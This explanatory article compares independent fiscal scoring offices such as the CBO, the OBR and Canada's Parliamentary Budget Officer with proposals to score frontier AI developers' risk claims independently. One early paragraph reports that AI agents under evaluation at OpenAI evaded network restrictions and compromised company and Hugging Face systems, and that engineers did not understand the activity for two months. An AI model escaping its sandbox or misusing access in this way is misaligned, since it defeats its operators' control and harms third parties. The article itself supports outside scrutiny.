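# Independent fiscal scoring offices as a model for scoring AI risk claims

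## What fiscal scoring offices are and why they are proposed as a model for AI

A fiscal scoring office is a public body, independent of the politicians whose claims it judges, that publishes its own estimate of what a policy will cost. The two best known are the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the United States and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in the United Kingdom. Such offices are a type of fiscal council, also called an independent fiscal institution. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a manual from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines a fiscal council as a permanent agency with an official mandate to assess a government's fiscal plans and performance publicly and free of partisan influence.

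Parliaments and governments created fiscal scoring offices because whoever proposes a policy usually has the best information about what it will cost, and also wants the cost to look low. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has a similar problem, because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, assess for themselves how dangerous those models are. Several recent proposals for outside checks on AI look something like a fiscal scoring office.

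### Judging one's own claims

In the early 1990s, the Clinton administration proposed a national health plan that it said would reduce the federal deficit over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the plan would instead increase the deficit over that period. The disagreement helped defeat the plan, according to *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce, 2024).

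The White House need not have lied to produce a favourable estimate. The cost of a plan that size depends on a long chain of guesses about how patients, employers and insurers will behave, and a team that wants the plan to pass can settle each doubtful guess in the plan's favour. An outsider who sees only the total cannot tell that this has happened. Detecting it takes someone who can redo the estimate and does not answer to whoever made the first one. This second estimate is called a re-estimate, and producing re-estimates is the main purpose of a scoring office.

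Suppose a developer has just trained a new model and must say how likely it is to help somebody build a biological weapon or to escape its operators' control. The developer's statement, whether in words ("very low") or as a probability, is a risk claim. The developer ran most of the tests, keeps the logs and decides how much of either to publish. It also stands to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a company testing its own product as "judge and party at once". The paper cites a press estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can be sincere and still find the reassuring reading of an ambiguous test more persuasive.

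AI companies and the public differ in what they know at least as much as they differ in their incentives. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The engineers had full access and still needed two months, so someone relying on the company's published assurances could not have discovered the problem.

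### The vocabulary of a budget

A government runs a deficit in any year it spends more than it collects. Its debt is what it still owes from past borrowing. A government that halves its deficit is still spending more than it collects, so its debt can keep growing.

Estimators measure the cost of a new policy against a baseline, which is a projection of what would happen without it. CBO's baseline projects spending and revenue for ten years, assuming that current laws generally stay the same (*An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, 2026). A score is the official estimate of how a bill would change spending, revenue and the deficit relative to that baseline. In Britain, a score is called a costing.

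Suppose the baseline shows a deficit of $100 billion in some future year, and a bill for a new child benefit would raise it to $112 billion. The bill's score for that year is a $12 billion increase in the deficit. The estimator does the same for every year in the budget window, usually ten years in the US and five in the UK, and adds up the results. If the baseline had already included the child benefit, the same bill would score at zero. Scoring offices therefore follow fixed rules, called scoring conventions, about what a score counts, which years it covers and which baseline it uses.

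Fiscal rules give ministers as much reason to skew forecasts as to skew costings. A fiscal rule is a limit on deficits or debt that a government sets for itself or accepts from outside. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 122 economies had at least one by the end of 2024. Many rules apply to future years. At present, the main British rule requires the current budget, roughly revenue minus day-to-day spending, to be in surplus in 2029–30. Until then, compliance can only be judged from a forecast, so whoever writes the forecast can satisfy the rule by predicting slightly more growth.

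When Britain first adopted fiscal rules, its finance ministry, the Treasury, wrote the forecasts that decided whether the government had kept them. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) recall in *The OBR* that critics thought the Treasury started from the result ministers wanted and worked backwards. In the United States, President Ronald Reagan said he could cut taxes, raise defence spending and balance the budget at the same time, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publicly challenged the optimistic economic assumptions his claim depended on.

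### How the offices arose

For most of the twentieth century, the US Congress had the constitutional power to tax and spend but no budget estimates of its own. It relied on estimates and forecasts from the White House budget office, now called the Office of Management and Budget, and the executive agencies. Members of Congress "were often suspicious of what they were told", as Alice Rivlin, the first director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), put it in Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*. Suspicion turned into open conflict when President Richard Nixon signed spending bills and then refused to spend money on programmes he opposed. Congress responded by passing the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which, among much else, created CBO. Nixon, by then politically very weak, signed it on 12 July 1974, a month before he resigned.

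The House and Senate disagreed about what they had created. The House wanted little more than cost estimates, while the Senate wanted an agency that also analysed policy. Robert Reischauer, who later ran CBO, compared the House's idea to a manhole. Congress would lift the cover and drop in a bill, and twenty minutes later a piece of paper with the cost on it would come back up. Each chamber backed its own candidate for director, and the deadlock lasted for months, until a scandal ended the career of Wilbur Mills, a powerful House committee chairman, and opened the way to a compromise. Rivlin, the Senate's choice, took office on 24 February 1975. She decided early that CBO would estimate costs and set out options but would never tell Congress what to do, and her successors have kept to that.

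The Dutch fiscal scoring office, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), is older than the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In Britain, George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, and Parliament gave it a legal footing in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which oversees the OBR, lists the office's duties under the Act and its charter. The OBR must forecast the economy and the public finances twice a year, looking five years ahead, judge whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, and report on the accuracy of its own past forecasts.

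CBO and the OBR began in different ways. Congress created CBO during a fight with the executive branch, to end the executive's monopoly on budget numbers. The UK government set up the OBR by giving up its own control over the official forecasts, in the hope that people would then believe them. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the most fundamental difference between the two is that CBO exists to give Congress a source of information independent of the executive.

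Independent fiscal councils spread quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, when many governments needed to persuade lenders that their finances were sound. Alonso and colleagues count 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than double the number in 2010. Europe has the most, partly because European Union rules require independent oversight of budgets, but emerging economies account for most of the recent growth. Fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have a council to monitor those rules.

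### Forecasting, scoring and commenting

These 54 bodies do not all do the same work, and three jobs in particular are easy to run together.

A few fiscal scoring offices write the official forecast on which the government builds its budget. By Curtice and colleagues' count, the only national bodies in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) that do this are the OBR, the Dutch CPB and Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau. The finance ministries in these countries have no rival official forecast to defend. The OBR's remit is unusually wide even among these three, since it also examines the cost of government measures and judges whether the government has met its own targets. In Belgium and the Netherlands, other public bodies check the targets.

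CBO is known for scoring individual bills. The law requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full House or Senate committee approves, and it publishes about a thousand estimates a year. It also forecasts the economy and the budget, because it needs a baseline to score against, and each year it re-estimates the president's whole budget using its own methods. The president's budget office still produces its own figures, and the Clinton health plan shows what can happen when the two sets disagree.

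CBO often produces scores jointly with the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of members from both chambers of Congress. JCT's staff estimate how much revenue tax bills will raise or lose, and CBO must by law use their estimates. For the large climate and tax bill of 2022, JCT estimated the cost of the clean energy tax credits, CBO estimated the cost of the clean energy grants, and the two worked out together how the parts would affect each other.

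Most other fiscal councils assess the finance ministry's forecast, saying publicly whether it is plausible and sometimes offering an alternative. In the IMF's data, 81 per cent of councils assess forecasts, 31 per cent prepare them, and 39 per cent estimate the cost of measures; many do more than one of these. Only a handful of countries oblige the government to use the council's forecast. Some others, such as Spain, have a weaker "comply or explain" arrangement, under which a government that departs from the council's view may have to say why.

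The three jobs place different demands on politicians. A minister keeps control of the official forecast if the council only comments on it, but risks embarrassment. Once the forecast is handed over, the minister may learn from somebody else, weeks before a budget, that there is less money than expected.

### Why anyone would borrow this for AI

Journalists and campaigners have used the same homework metaphor for fiscal policy and AI. Public Finance's *What role should the OBR play in the fiscal process?* (2025) notes that the British have cast the OBR as, among other things, a fussy teacher "marking the government's homework". In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of outside checks on AI complains that laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks but leave them "grading their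 own homework".

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the voluntary commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for assessments of large-scale risk but largely leave the methods open. The code of practice under the EU Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers do not agree on what the state of the art is. An AI developer that wants a flattering result therefore has more room to produce one than a finance ministry does, because the ministry has to work within known accounting categories and the developer can choose its own.

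On AI risk, legislators are roughly where Congress was on the budget before 1974. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science, but abolished it in the 1990s. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, specialists on Congress say lobbyists, companies and outside groups have filled the gap. Members who want to know how dangerous a model is must largely ask people with a stake in the answer.

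Several proposals would supply part of what is missing:

- Policy Exchange, a British think tank, wants an Office for Superintelligence that would work like the OBR, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. It would advise public bodies and audit how well the government has prepared for AI. Developers' risk claims are not part of its job.
- *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) deals with a single central project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It proposes a team, separate from those managing the risks, that would put a probability on catastrophe at each stage of development. That comes close to a score, but the team would belong to the project it was scoring.
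- Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body that would publish reasoned judgements on developers' answers about who can stop a dangerous decision. It would have no veto. It would not examine the models or give ratings either, so it would produce nothing like a cost estimate.
- Bills in Ohio and in Congress would have government license private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). One of them, the FRONTIER AI Act of July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out.

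A fiscal scoring office would publish its own estimate of catastrophic risk next to the developer's, and none of the four would have a public office do this.

Such an office is attractive partly because it needs little formal power. CBO's estimates are advisory, and Congress can pass a bill whatever the score. A government that would never let an outside body veto an AI model's release might still tolerate one that publishes a number. This lack of power is also the obvious reason for doubt. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that warning, auditing and publishing do not amount to control, which they define as an identifiable person being able to stop the system while stopping it still makes a difference. By that standard, CBO controls nothing, and an AI equivalent wouldn't either. The case for copying CBO rests on the belief that a credible public number can change what powerful people do even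 though it cannot stop them.

That belief has been tested in budgeting for fifty years, with mixed results. The question is which of the arrangements for producing, protecting and enforcing a score could also work for claims about AI risk.

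## How a score is produced

Much of the scoring at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) happens before a bill is finished. While drafting, committee staff call or email CBO's analysts to ask what different versions would cost, and the analysts answer thousands of these requests a year. The answers are preliminary. While a draft is private, CBO keeps both its answers and the name of the committee that asked confidential, so members can drop an expensive idea without others learning that they considered it. Once a proposal is public, CBO gives its preliminary figures to anyone who asks.

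### From committee vote to published estimate

After a full committee approves the bill, CBO's analysts prepare a formal estimate of what the text would cost as written. They don't consider what its sponsors say they meant or guess at later amendments. When a bill is vague, the analysts have to decide a lot themselves. One 2019 bill required the Department of Education to study the condition of every public school in the country but did not specify how. The analysts asked experts what the department would probably do, then assumed it would use existing data, surveys and inspections at a sample of schools, as CBO (2025) explains in a primer on uncertainty. The score would have been higher if they had expected extensive site visits.

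Next the analyst builds a model, which can be anything from a spreadsheet to a large simulation. Analysts often break an unknown cost into quantities that somebody has counted. A 2023 rail safety bill would have set up a fund to repay communities for dealing with spills of hazardous materials. Using information from the Department of Transportation, CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of roughly $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. For a 2019 law that gave disability benefits to more Vietnam veterans, the analysts started with the Pentagon's count of those who had served in the relevant waters, then estimated how many were still alive, how many had an illness that the government attributes to the herbicide Agent Orange, and how many already received a payment.

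CBO sometimes has to score a bill without complete data. The federal government does not fully track how much gold, silver and copper miners take from its land, so when a bill proposed a royalty on those metals, CBO estimated output from a report on Nevada gold, national production figures and maps of mines. For a bill that gave service members longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, CBO estimated that 75 per cent would join, but acknowledged that it had limited information.

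Colleagues at several levels then review the draft. Every estimate must use the same economic forecast and baseline, so an analyst cannot assume a different rate of inflation for one bill. CBO sends the finished estimate to the bill's sponsor and the relevant committees, and posts it on its website soon afterwards.

Many estimates are short. CBO's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) is two pages long. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress every year on the threat from terrorists who use generative AI. A House committee approved it on 3 September 2025, and CBO's estimate is dated 16 October. CBO concluded from the cost of similar work that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over five years. The estimate ends with the names of the analyst and the reviewer, followed by the director's signature.

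### Measuring against the baseline

Written out in full, the definition of a score is:

score = the sum, over every year of the budget window, of (deficit with the bill − deficit in the baseline)

A positive score means that the bill adds to the deficit. The analyst who estimates the bill's cost has no say over the baseline against which it is measured. The baseline exists before the bill arrives, and Congress has set some of its rules by law. As CBO notes, section 257 of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 contains instructions for projecting spending and revenue. Other rules come from Congress's Budget Committees, the White House budget office and a presidential commission of 1967.

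Because the baseline follows current law, the scorer normally assumes that a temporary tax cut will expire on schedule, even if Congress is widely expected to renew it. This means the scorer doesn't have to predict votes, but it also gives politicians a reason to fight over which baseline to use.

Following current law can still require a good deal of forecasting. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, ties its benefits to the cost of a standard basket of groceries. By law, the Department of Agriculture must reassess that basket every five years. A reassessment for 2022, together with the usual inflation adjustment, raised its cost by about 23 per cent. CBO expects the reassessments due in 2027 and 2032 to raise it again, and includes those increases in its baseline. A 2024 bill proposed to limit increases in the basket's cost to general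 inflation. The bill's savings therefore depended on increases that the department had not yet made and might never make. CBO describes a score as the difference between two uncertain things.

### Static and behavioural estimates

Suppose smokers buy 10 billion packs of cigarettes a year and pay a tax of $1.00 on each. A bill raises the tax to $1.50. A static estimate applies the new rate to the old sales, assuming smokers don't react. A behavioural estimate assumes they will buy fewer packs, in this example 5 per cent fewer.

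| | Packs sold | Tax per pack | Revenue | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 billion | $1.00 | $10.00 billion | none |
| Static estimate | 10 billion | $1.50 | $15.00 billion | +$5.00 billion |
| Behavioural estimate | 9.5 billion | $1.50 | $14.25 billion | +$4.25 billion |

The extra revenue lowers the deficit, so the behavioural score is −$4.25 billion a year, or −$42.5 billion over ten years if nothing else changes. (For a real bill, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation would do this sum.)

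The answer depends heavily on that 5 per cent. If sales fell by a third, the higher tax would raise nothing extra. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes that smokers' responses to a rise in tobacco duty, such as cutting down, changing products or buying on the illicit market, reduce the static yield by about 80 per cent. In the example, that would leave $1 billion of the $5 billion.

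Estimators usually express such reactions as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 per cent. The OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014) gives several. When fuel prices fall by 1 per cent, drivers buy only 0.07 per cent more fuel at first and 0.13 per cent more in the long run, so a static estimate of a fuel duty cut is fairly accurate. People with high incomes react far more strongly, partly because they can move income from one year to another. In 2012 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 45 per cent. The static estimate of the cost was £3.8 billion a year by 2015–16, but the OBR's estimate after allowing for behaviour was £100 million.

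When the government closes a tax loophole, some of the people who used it will find another, so analysts at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, use a separate rule of thumb to reduce the expected yield. Their guidelines assume that a narrow law aimed at one scheme used by aggressive avoiders will lose 80 to 100 per cent of its yield by the end of the forecast, while a very broad law that leaves almost no way round it will lose 5 to 10 per cent.

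### Dynamic scoring

CBO's conventional estimates include reactions of this kind but hold the size of the economy fixed. Dynamic scoring lets it change. If a cut in company tax leads firms to invest more, output and wages may rise, and the taxes on those wages will bring back some of the lost revenue. CBO makes the conventional estimate first, then adds this feedback using what its *Explaining Analytical Methods* calls a budgetary feedback model, which turns changes in the economy into changes in the budget. In Britain, the OBR uses "dynamic" more loosely, for behavioural effects of every kind, so what it calls dynamic scoring can be something CBO would call conventional.

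In 2015 the House of Representatives adopted a rule requiring dynamic estimates for major bills. The Senate's rules, a budget resolution or either chamber's Budget Committee can also require them. Congress may instead ask for a dynamic estimate to supplement the conventional one.

Supporters argue that a score should show a bill's full effect on the deficit, so if the bill makes the economy grow, an estimate that ignores the growth is wrong in a predictable direction. The effect could be large. HMRC studied the British government's plan to cut the main rate of company tax from 28 to 20 per cent, using a model that traces how prices, wages and investment adjust to one another across the economy. It found that the cuts would eventually raise national output by 0.6 to 0.8 per cent and cost 45 to 60 per cent less overall than the static estimate.

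The OBR's treatment of that study also states the case against dynamic scoring well. HMRC's model took no account of how the central bank would respond. The OBR accepted a similar boost to investment but raised its forecasts for wages, consumption and output by less than the study implied. Its growth forecasts had already proved too optimistic, and including the full effects would have made them worse. The OBR quotes the Institute for Fiscal Studies' warning that a perfect dynamic score would mean answering "virtually every question, theoretical and empirical, that has ever been asked in economics". It also observes that interest groups are keener on dynamic scoring for tax cuts with helpful side effects than for tax changes with harmful ones.

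How much feedback matters varies from bill to bill. In analyses separate from its cost estimates, CBO has generally found that the feedback from large tax and spending changes has a small effect on the budget compared with the direct effect. In those cases, the conventional score is nearly right, and modelling the feedback mostly adds disputable assumptions. The British company tax cuts suggest that the feedback is not always so small.

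The OBR avoids part of the problem by estimating economy-wide effects for a budget as a whole instead of assigning them to single measures. It uses published multipliers for the short-run effect on demand. An extra £1 of public investment adds £1 to national output in the first year, while £1 of tax cuts adds about 33p, and both effects fade to nothing by the fifth year. The OBR adds lasting effects only where it finds good evidence for them. In March 2023, for instance, it judged that the government's childcare and other labour market policies would raise employment by 110,000 within five years. The gains from growth therefore appear in the official forecast but not in the costing of any single measure, so no minister can cite a costing to show that a particular tax cut pays for itself.

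### How the OBR certifies a costing

In Britain, the government is responsible for drafting all policy costings and the OBR for scrutinising them, under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2011) between the OBR, the Treasury, HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit system.

Seven to nine weeks before a budget, the Treasury gives the OBR a list of measures that the Chancellor is considering. For each one, the department that would run it writes a costing note, which sets out the policy and estimates what it will raise or cost in every year of the forecast. The OBR's staff then question the baseline, the evidence on behaviour and whether officials could administer the measure. The department revises the note and the OBR questions it again, mostly in writing, until the OBR is satisfied or time runs out. Difficult cases go to a formal meeting called a star chamber.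 Ministers abandon many of the measures during this process, and the OBR keeps the notes on those measures secret. In the early 2010s, a typical package ended up with 50 to 60 measures.

The OBR can then certify the costing as "reasonable and central", disagree with it, or state that it had too little time or information to judge. If it disagrees, it puts its own figure into the official forecast and explains why. By March 2014 it had never needed to do this. Some costings do go uncertified. The OBR (2018) could not certify three at that year's Budget, and the OBR (2022) certified all but two at the Spring Statement. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, left one uncertified because the government had changed details of the measure after the deadline and the OBR had not been able to check the new version. The OBR had no concerns about the method.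 It used the government's figure and promised to return to it.

A record this clean is hard to interpret from outside, because a lenient auditor would produce much the same one. The OBR reports that it asked for more information or changes on many of the draft costings before the October 2026 Budget, which suggests that the real disagreements take place in private and the public sees only the corrected versions.

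The public learns a little more from the uncertainty rating. For each costing, the OBR grades the uncertainty in the data, the behavioural response and the modelling. It identifies the most concerning of the three, then assigns an overall rating. In its main report it highlights every measure rated "high" or "very high", and a public database lists the ratings back to December 2014. The OBR describes the ratings as subjective on its *Policy costings* page.

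Uncertainty depends more on the kind of policy than on its size. A change to the income tax allowance can involve very large sums, but HMRC has detailed records of what people earn and models that have worked before. By contrast, in its 2012 Autumn Statement the government counted on revenue from an agreement with Switzerland to tax money that British residents kept there. Hardly anyone knew how much money there was or how its owners would respond. The OBR, which did not yet publish ratings, flagged the costing as particularly uncertain, and the agreement raised far less than forecast. A rating would have given the same warning, but ratings don't include a range in pounds or indicate whether a costing is more likely to be too high or too low.

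### Estimating from scratch or auditing

CBO mostly makes its own estimates, though it takes its tax figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation and gets much of its evidence from the agencies that will run a programme. The OBR's main job is to audit the government's estimates, but it also writes the baseline forecast and decides alone how a budget will affect the wider economy.

The difference matters most when the people who have the information also have a stake in the estimate. A 2019 bill would have made clear that the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, was responsible for the medical care of all Native Americans held in certain detention centres, wherever they came from. The agency thought the bill could oblige it to provide significantly more care, with more clinic hours and more staff. CBO consulted the agency, the Bureau of Indian Affairs and committee staff,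 and concluded that the bill only cleared up occasional confusion about whom a local clinic had to treat. It therefore estimated no significant cost. Under the British procedure, the agency would have written the first estimate, and the auditor would have had to persuade the agency to lower it.

Auditing still has advantages. Departmental analysts usually know the data and the practical problems better than any outsider, and they have to defend their assumptions to someone who can publicly refuse to endorse their estimate. The government and the scorer also normally agree on one figure, whereas Washington may have two competing ones.

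The weakness is that the department chooses the method and the starting assumptions. Several different figures may be reasonable, and a department will be tempted to choose the most convenient. The OBR's test includes the word "central" to rule this out, but the OBR has to notice the bias before it can object. It also needs time to check the figure. When a measure arrives or changes too late, an auditor with no estimate of its own can only put the government's number in the forecast, as happened in October 2026.

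### Reporting uncertainty

CBO publishes a single figure for each cost, aimed at the middle of the likely outcomes. *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*, by the National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, notes that enforcing budget rules requires a single figure because Congress cannot easily test a range against a spending limit.

A middle estimate may not resemble any likely outcome. In 2012 the Supreme Court left each state free to decide whether to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. CBO estimated what share of the people affected lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, and weighed the possibilities together instead of predicting each state's choice. An average is the right number for a budget, but it doesn't show how much a bad year could cost. In the rail safety estimate, CBO expected most spills to cost less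 than $230,000 and the worst to cost several times as much.

The OBR goes further with its forecasts and publishes probabilities. A fan chart shows the central forecast as a line with shaded bands spreading out around it, each successive pair covering another 20 per cent of the probability. In October 2026 the OBR forecast inflation of 3½ per cent for 2027, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 4½ per cent and a similar chance that it would fall below 2½. The OBR bases the width of the bands on its past forecast errors. This method relies on future errors resembling past ones, and the bands are no wider in a crisis than in a calm year.

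The OBR also publishes scenarios. In the same forecast, a higher and longer peak in energy prices would add £17 billion to borrowing in 2027–28, and a lower path would reduce it by £12 billion. Small errors in forecasting receipts or spending matter because borrowing is the difference between them. By the end of the forecast, each exceeds £1.5 trillion, so a 1 per cent error in either shifts borrowing by at least £15 billion, which was the government's entire margin against its main fiscal rule.

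Sometimes the scorers give no figure. The estimate for the AI terrorism bill lists the ten-year cost of spending that Congress must approve separately as "not estimated", because CBO by convention normally costs such spending over five years. CBO is more likely to be unable to estimate effects that fall outside the ten-year window or that the scoring rules exclude. It may mention these as extra information, and it describes them in words when it cannot quantify them. The OBR's charter similarly requires it to list effects that it cannot quantify with reasonable accuracy as risks to the forecast. In October 2026 the OBR judged that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce what the economy can produce, but by an amount too uncertain to include. It made no explicit adjustment, which has the same effect on the central forecast as an estimate of zero.

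## How the law protects the scorers' independence

Almost every step in scoring involves a judgement that some politician would want to go the other way. Politicians who cannot talk an analyst out of a figure may still be able to replace the head of the office, cut its budget or rewrite its instructions. How easily they can do so depends on the law that set up the office and on customs the law doesn't mention.

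### Choosing the head of the office

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* reprints the American law on choosing CBO's director. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, a senior senator, choose the director jointly after considering recommendations from the House and Senate Budget Committees. They must choose "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of his fitness". The director serves a four-year term and can be reappointed any number of times. The U.S. president, whose budget CBO re-estimates every year, has no part in the choice.

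The statute does not specify what happens if the Speaker and the president pro tempore disagree, or who would stop them from choosing a party loyalist. By custom, the two Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate, and the leaders have always accepted the recommendation, according to press reports collected by the Congressional Research Service. The Service warns that, because the arrangement is informal, the committees could come into conflict over it.

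Custom also decides whether a director stays. Roll Call's *Sources* (2019) reported that Keith Hall wanted another term in 2019, but the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee preferred someone else. Phillip Swagel got the job. Four years later, a Republican Speaker and a Democratic president pro tempore reappointed him, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel's Term as Budget Office Director*. A Democratic senator called him "a fair arbiter" in a statement from the House Budget Committee (2023). His term ends on 3 January 2027, when the Republicans give up control of Congress, but the law lets him stay until someone succeeds him.

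The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has a different weakness. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term. A long term protects whoever holds the post, including a loyalist, so the appointment matters more. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that President Donald Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, on 16 November 2026. GAO had found that the administration repeatedly broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, and the comptroller general can sue over such withholding.

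In Britain, the Chancellor nominates the chair of the OBR and the two other members of its Budget Responsibility Committee. These three people are legally responsible for the forecasts, and each appointment needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. According to the Treasury Committee, George Osborne added this veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* limits each of the three to two five-year terms. The OBR also has at least two non-executive members, who keep its work under review. The OBR nominates them and the Chancellor appoints them, without a vote by the Treasury Committee.

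The Treasury Committee uses its hearings to check for political influence. When the economist Jonathan Haskel appeared as the nominee for chair, MPs asked whether anyone had suggested changes to his written answers, whether the government had approached him to apply, and whether he had ever joined a political party. He answered no to the first two questions and said he had belonged to the Putney Labour party when he was about 20 (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 15 July 2026).

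### Dismissal

The law on dismissing CBO's director is a single sentence: "The Director may be removed by either House by resolution." It lists no grounds and requires no hearing. The leaders of both chambers must take part in appointing a director, but either chamber can remove one over the other's objection. Neither chamber had done so by 2019, when the Congressional Research Service last updated its list of directors. Directors had either resigned or left around the end of their terms. The political consequences of a dismissal have protected them, since there are almost no legal obstacles.

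British law lists the grounds on which the Chancellor can dismiss a member of the OBR. They are long absence, bankruptcy, misconduct, breaking the terms of the appointment, and being "otherwise unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. A Chancellor could interpret that last phrase broadly, and the Act also lets the Chancellor set some of the terms that a member could be dismissed for breaking. A separate rule gives the three forecasters stronger protection by requiring the Treasury Committee's consent before any of them is dismissed.

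The committee's veto over dismissal didn't apply the one time a chair left early, because he resigned. In November 2025 outsiders obtained the OBR's Budget report before the Chancellor had spoken. Richard Hughes, the chair, said in evidence to the UK Parliament that he started an investigation, took full responsibility for the failings it found and resigned the day it reported. The committee had approved his second term only that May. It would also have no vote if ministers pressed a chair to resign.

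### When nobody holds the post

Hughes resigned on 1 December 2025. The Treasury advertised the job on 20 February 2026, and on 23 June the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, named Haskel as her choice. The committee questioned him on 15 July and consented to his appointment the next day. During the seven and a half months without a chair, the two remaining members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, ran the office and produced the March forecasts.

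MPs and the Treasury disagreed about whether the OBR could lawfully operate without a chair. John Grady, a Labour member of the committee, argued that an office without a chair was not properly constituted, because the Act says the OBR "is to consist of" a chair and others. Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, replied that it was operating fully within the Act, as the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 16 June records. Bell's legal argument was stronger, because another paragraph provides that a vacancy does not invalidate anything the OBR does. But Grady's concern remains, because that paragraph sets no deadline for filling the post, so a Chancellor who preferred to have no chair could leave it vacant for a long time.

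Delay also weakens the committee's veto. The committee had asked for nominations at least four and a half months before a chair leaves, to leave time to find a second candidate if it rejected the first. A sudden resignation makes that impossible, but the Treasury then gave the committee only three weeks' notice of the hearing, according to Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026), a summary of the committee's report. The Treasury must give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a Budget, and Grady had calculated that notice of a 28 October Budget would fall in mid-August. If the MPs had rejected Haskel in July, the OBR would probably have had to prepare a second forecast without a chair.

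Bell said that no chair had resigned before and that the Treasury was following its normal process. That may well be true, but the veto is weaker either way, because the committee can reject a candidate but cannot make the Treasury nominate one. The committee consented this time and warned that a future committee could ignore any request to hurry.

Once Haskel was in office, the law did give him some protection from politics. Within a week of the committee's decision, John Healey replaced Reeves as Chancellor in a new government under Andy Burnham, according to Investment Week's *John Healey named Chancellor of the Exchequer in 'surprise' appointment* (2026). Healey had not picked Haskel as chair, but he could not dismiss him without the committee's consent.

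CBO has had longer gaps between permanent directors. Two acting directors ran it in turn between April 1987 and March 1989, and another served for just over a year from the end of 2005. By law, a director whose term has expired can stay on, and if the director leaves, the deputy takes over.

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO), who costs proposals and analyses the public finances for Parliament, at first had little protection from dismissal. The *Parliament of Canada Act* (2006) originally made the PBO an officer of the Library of Parliament who served "during pleasure", meaning that the cabinet could end the appointment when it liked. After early disputes over information, money and staff, which the OECD recounts, Parliament rewrote the law in 2017. The cabinet must now consult the party leaders and win a vote in both chambers before it appoints a PBO. The term is seven years, and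 the cabinet can remove the PBO only for cause and only if both chambers request it.

On paper, that is stronger protection than CBO or the OBR has. But the current *Parliament of Canada Act* (1985) also lets the cabinet fill a vacancy for up to six months without a vote. The cabinet did this in September 2025, when Yves Giroux's term ended with no successor ready. The interim officer, Jason Jacques, soon described the government's fiscal path as "unsustainable". Opposition Conservatives wanted him appointed permanently and accused the government of keeping him on a "short leash". His appointment ran out on 2 March 2026, and the government again had nobody to replace him, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *The clock is ticking for Ottawa* (2026).

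Canadian law gives the power to publish to the Parliamentary Budget Officer personally. When the post fell vacant in 2026, the office announced in *Operational Update During Parliamentary Budget Officer Vacancy* (2026) that it would publish no new reports and take no new requests. Staff could only carry on with work they had already started. This lasted until Annette Ryan took up the post on 22 April. The House of Commons vote to approve her should have shown wide support, but it split along party lines, 164 to 153, with the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois against, according to Narcity's *MPs approve Annette Ryan as next PBO* (2026).

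| | CBO | OBR | Canada's PBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Speaker and Senate president pro tempore | Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | Cabinet, after votes in both chambers |
| Term | 4 years, renewable without limit | 5 years, at most twice | 7 years, renewable up to 14 in all |
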